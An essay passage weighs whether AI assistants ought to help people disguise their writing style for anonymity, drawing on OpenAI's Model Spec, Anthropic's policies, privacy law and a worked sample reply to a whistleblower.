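The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, prohibits them from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online (OpenAI, 2025). A model could give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The rule doesn't settle whether the authorship of an unsigned text is private information. An employee who deliberately left her name off a text would say that it is, but a historian who asks who wrote an anonymous pamphlet from 1790 is doing ordinary research.

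OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares it with an earlier version and finds the two similar overall, but the stated purpose of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. He thinks this change is for the worse, though it could be an improvement for anonymous writers, provided OpenAI counts the link between a person and an unsigned text as private.

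Two of the new version's five core values bear on disguise. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours helping the employee. Acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, and that would cover the manager she accuses. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI expects models to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", and a request for a disguise may often be one of these.

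In some examples from the 2025 version, the model was to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous. It was to refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same answer. These examples suggest that a model should rewrite a workplace complaint for someone who shows no sign of malice.

For imitation, the closest example is a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model was supposed to refuse and suggest other ways to deal with the delay. Emailing a payment request in a colleague's style is similar. The example gives less guidance on a speechwriter who drafts in a minister's style, or a son who wants one more letter that sounds like his late father.

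Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. The January 2026 version of the constitution includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in a long, unranked list of values for Claude to weigh. This gives Claude a reason not to unmask the employee, but no set way to weigh that reason against a user's wish for an answer.

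Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, is more specific. The September 2025 version prohibits misusing private information and tracking people's location or communications without their consent. It also prohibits impersonating a human by presenting Claude's output as human-written. Read literally, this could cover a complaint that Claude rewords and the employee then posts as her own. The rule seems to be aimed at bots that pose as people, but it has no exception for a case like hers.

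### The case for helping

Some people need anonymity for their safety. Desai and colleagues name whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. If a survivor asks for legal advice on a forum, a former partner who reads it may recognise her favourite phrases. Lermen and colleagues also describe a stalker who knows the victim's name and looks for her pseudonymous accounts. Most people who ask for a rewrite are probably not in such danger. But an assistant can't tell who is without asking why they want it, and the answer creates another record of what they are trying to hide.

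Identifying an author is also easy already, with either a search agent or a single prompt. If assistants refused to disguise texts but continued to name authors, they would help only the people searching. Assistants can refuse to identify people and also help them hide, but refusal alone gives no protection against an opponent who runs his own model.

If AI assistants refused to help people disguise themselves, the refusal would most affect people with few alternatives. A good writer can change her style by hand, and a programmer can set up a rewriting model at home, but Wang and colleagues found no actively maintained disguise tool that seemed accessible to non-technical users.

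However, an assistant's help makes the most difference to unskilled people, whether or not they are honest. It may add little for an expert fraudster but a lot for a clumsy one.

Suppose 100 unskilled people ask for a disguise, and one of them is a harasser. Helping all of them does more good than harm unless the harasser's disguise causes more than 99 times as much harm as the average honest person's disguise brings in benefits. Nobody appears to have measured the share of harassers or the harm their disguises cause. An honest person who wants to disguise a single complaint or forum post may be protecting her job or safety, so the harm would have to be large to outweigh the benefit. The case for helping is weaker for a service that writes in hundreds of distinct voices, because few honest people need one.

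### The case against, and the replies

A rewrite that protects the employee could also hide a harasser, a fraudster or someone who runs fake accounts. Wang and colleagues accept that their methods are dual use, but expect them on balance to strengthen the privacy of writers at risk. An assistant can refuse many harmful requests because of their content. Changing the style of a message doesn't remove a threat or make a request for a stranger's bank details less suspicious.

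Fake reviews are harder to spot because each one may look innocent. Someone who runs fake accounts usually needs many texts about the same product in different voices, while the employee needs one text in no particular voice. The assistant could respond to that difference, but the person running the accounts can hide it by starting a new chat for each review. The company that provides the assistant would then have to look for patterns across chats and accounts, which means monitoring all users more closely, including those who wanted help protecting their privacy.

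Disguise can also weaken forensic evidence. The man who killed Miriam Illes disguised his first anonymous letter but largely dropped the disguise in the second. A language model could have kept it up in both. The killer of Debbie Starbuck wrote emails in her name, so an assistant that disguised people's own writing but refused to forge messages would have been less useful to him. Investigators can seek the assistant's records, which may contain the original text, but a criminal who runs a model at home leaves no records with a company.

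Someone who writes an unsigned complaint doesn't promise to use their usual style, so disguising the wording need not deceive readers. Readers have more reason to object when writers make false claims about themselves, as Thomas MacMaster did when he blogged as a Syrian woman. An assistant could therefore remove signs of the employee's identity but decline to present her as a customer. It would need to allow some exceptions, since an abuse survivor who changes the name of her city when asking for advice may protect herself without misleading anyone about something that matters to them.

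A good disguise can also make someone else a suspect. Wang and colleagues point out that an opponent determined to act on a program's answer becomes more likely to accuse the wrong person. An assistant can reduce this risk by writing plainly and not copying any real person's habits, but it can't eliminate it. Much of the blame for a false accusation, though, belongs to whoever makes it on such weak evidence.

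False assurance is a more serious problem, because it hurts the people the assistant is trying to protect. If the employee believes that a rewrite has made her anonymous, she may post a complaint that she would otherwise have kept to herself. Yet a strong model can often still identify the writer after a rewrite. Refusing to help wouldn't remove the danger, since she might post the original instead. An assistant can do better by helping her and being accurate about the remaining risk of being identified. OpenAI took a general step in this direction in August, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

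### The assistant sees the original

An assistant has to read a text to disguise it. The company that runs the assistant may then hold the original, the rewrite and the writer's account details together. These records identify her far more reliably than any analysis of her style, and a data breach or court order could expose them.

According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's US privacy policy, the company may also train its models on the employee's prompts, files and audio unless she opts out. If a user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI also keeps information about contacts who have never used its services. So a colleague could give OpenAI the employee's contact details without her knowledge.

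An assistant that remembers its users creates a further risk. Suppose the employee asks for help with her complaint on Monday and with a status report to her manager on Friday. If the assistant uses everything it has stored about her, the report might mention that she is unhappy about overtime. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the memory rules in OpenAI's new Model Spec, describes a similar example, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The rules also require models to separate what a user has said from what they have inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.

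Under these rules, an assistant can partly meet a user's request not to be profiled. It can avoid bringing up old conversations and tell her how it has used her information. But it can't remove what it learned about her in training, and it may not have information about what the company stores. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to claim that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something without information to support the claim. As KIberblick points out, the rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

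An assistant that does more for its user generally has access to more of her information. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", agents that run all the time and work across whichever apps the user connects. If the employee connects her email and calendar, her dot could have access to her complaint, the invitation to the meeting that the complaint describes, and the names of everyone who attended. She shouldn't ask an agent with that much access to disguise anything for her.

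Wang and colleagues warn high-risk users against all online services, saying that relying on one would be an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower whose opponent monitors internet traffic. Encryption may hide what she sends, but a company that watches its network could still see her computer contact a translation or AI service shortly before her complaint appears.

Running a model on her own computer avoids this if her employer doesn't manage the computer and she deletes any saved chats. The model may be weaker than the best online ones, so she has to check its output more carefully for changes of meaning. Setting it up also takes some technical confidence, which many of the people who most need such a model don't have.

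Someone who must use an online assistant can keep the text to herself and ask only for general advice, such as what kinds of detail tend to reveal the author of a workplace complaint, or she can remove obvious identifiers before sending the text. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data* describes a free model that finds eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and can run on the user's own computer. It could redact a name in the complaint, but it isn't designed to change her writing style or to detect less obvious clues to her identity, such as a mention of a meeting that only six people attended.

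### Duties on the people who do the modelling

A disguise leaves all the work to the person at risk, and a single mistake may defeat it. Legal duties shift some of that work to the companies and people who build models of others. These duties are useful mainly against opponents who obey the law or can be sued.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object when an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" to justify profiling them. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or it needs the data for a legal claim. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the organisation must stop regardless. An objection can therefore work well against a shop that predicts what its customers will buy.

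Objecting under the GDPR works less well for an anonymous author. An employer in the EU that compared an anonymous complaint with its staff's emails might argue that it needed the results to sue. The employee who wrote the complaint would also have to know about the comparison, and objecting just after the complaint appeared would draw attention to her. The GDPR also doesn't cover individuals who act for purely personal reasons, so it may not reach a former partner who secretly searches for an abuse survivor's accounts.

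Many US rules on voices are state laws. Illinois regulates speaker recognition by requiring private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised public use of their voice, including a simulation of it, and over tools whose main purpose is to produce such copies. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness.

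These laws give the employee a claim against a company that sells a clone of her voice, if she lives where they apply. They do little about a scammer abroad who uses the clone to phone her bank. For that, she has to rely on the bank's checks and on fraud laws, which apply whatever tool the scammer used.

Legal duties and disguises therefore protect against different opponents. A person can use the law to challenge a marketing company that she could never fool, because it already has records of her purchases. A disguise is more useful against a stalker with a downloaded model. Refusals by AI assistants deter a third group, people who would snoop only if it were easy.

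### A sound reply to a whistleblower

Suppose the employee gives an online assistant this invented sentence and asks it to hide her style: "Honestly, I was sat in the budget meeting on 14 March when our finance director told the six of us to shift the Leeds overtime into April, so the quarter would look alright." A good reply might be:

> Before you send anything else, it's worth checking that you aren't using a work device, a work account or the office network. The company that runs me may keep this conversation, and I can't check what it stores, so a model on your own computer would be safer. Here is a plainer version: "Earlier this year, a senior manager told staff to record overtime in the quarter after it was worked, which made the earlier quarter's results look better." I changed the phrasing and removed the date, the place, the manager's job title and the number of people in the room.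 I kept the instruction because it is the point of your complaint, so anyone who knew about it could still be a suspect. It may help to consider how many people that is, though you don't need to tell me. I can't promise that nobody will trace this to you, now or later. If you could lose your job over it, I'd suggest speaking to a lawyer who handles whistleblowing cases before you post. A regulator may need the details I removed, and you could share those privately.

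The assistant gives the warning first because it is most useful before she sends more text. It doesn't ask for her name, her employer or proof of her story, since each answer would add to the record. It also doesn't strengthen her accusation, which matters to the finance director if she has misunderstood what happened.

The assistant shouldn't tell her that it has deleted the conversation or that the law will protect her. Legal protection depends on the country and often on whom she tells, and a post on a review site may be less protected than a report to a regulator. If she asks whether the assistant can tell who wrote the new version and it can't, it should say so and add that another model, or a manager who remembers the meeting, still might.

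If she then asks the assistant to make the complaint sound like Tom in accounts, it should refuse. The plain version already hides much of her style, and imitating Tom's would only give people a reason to suspect him.
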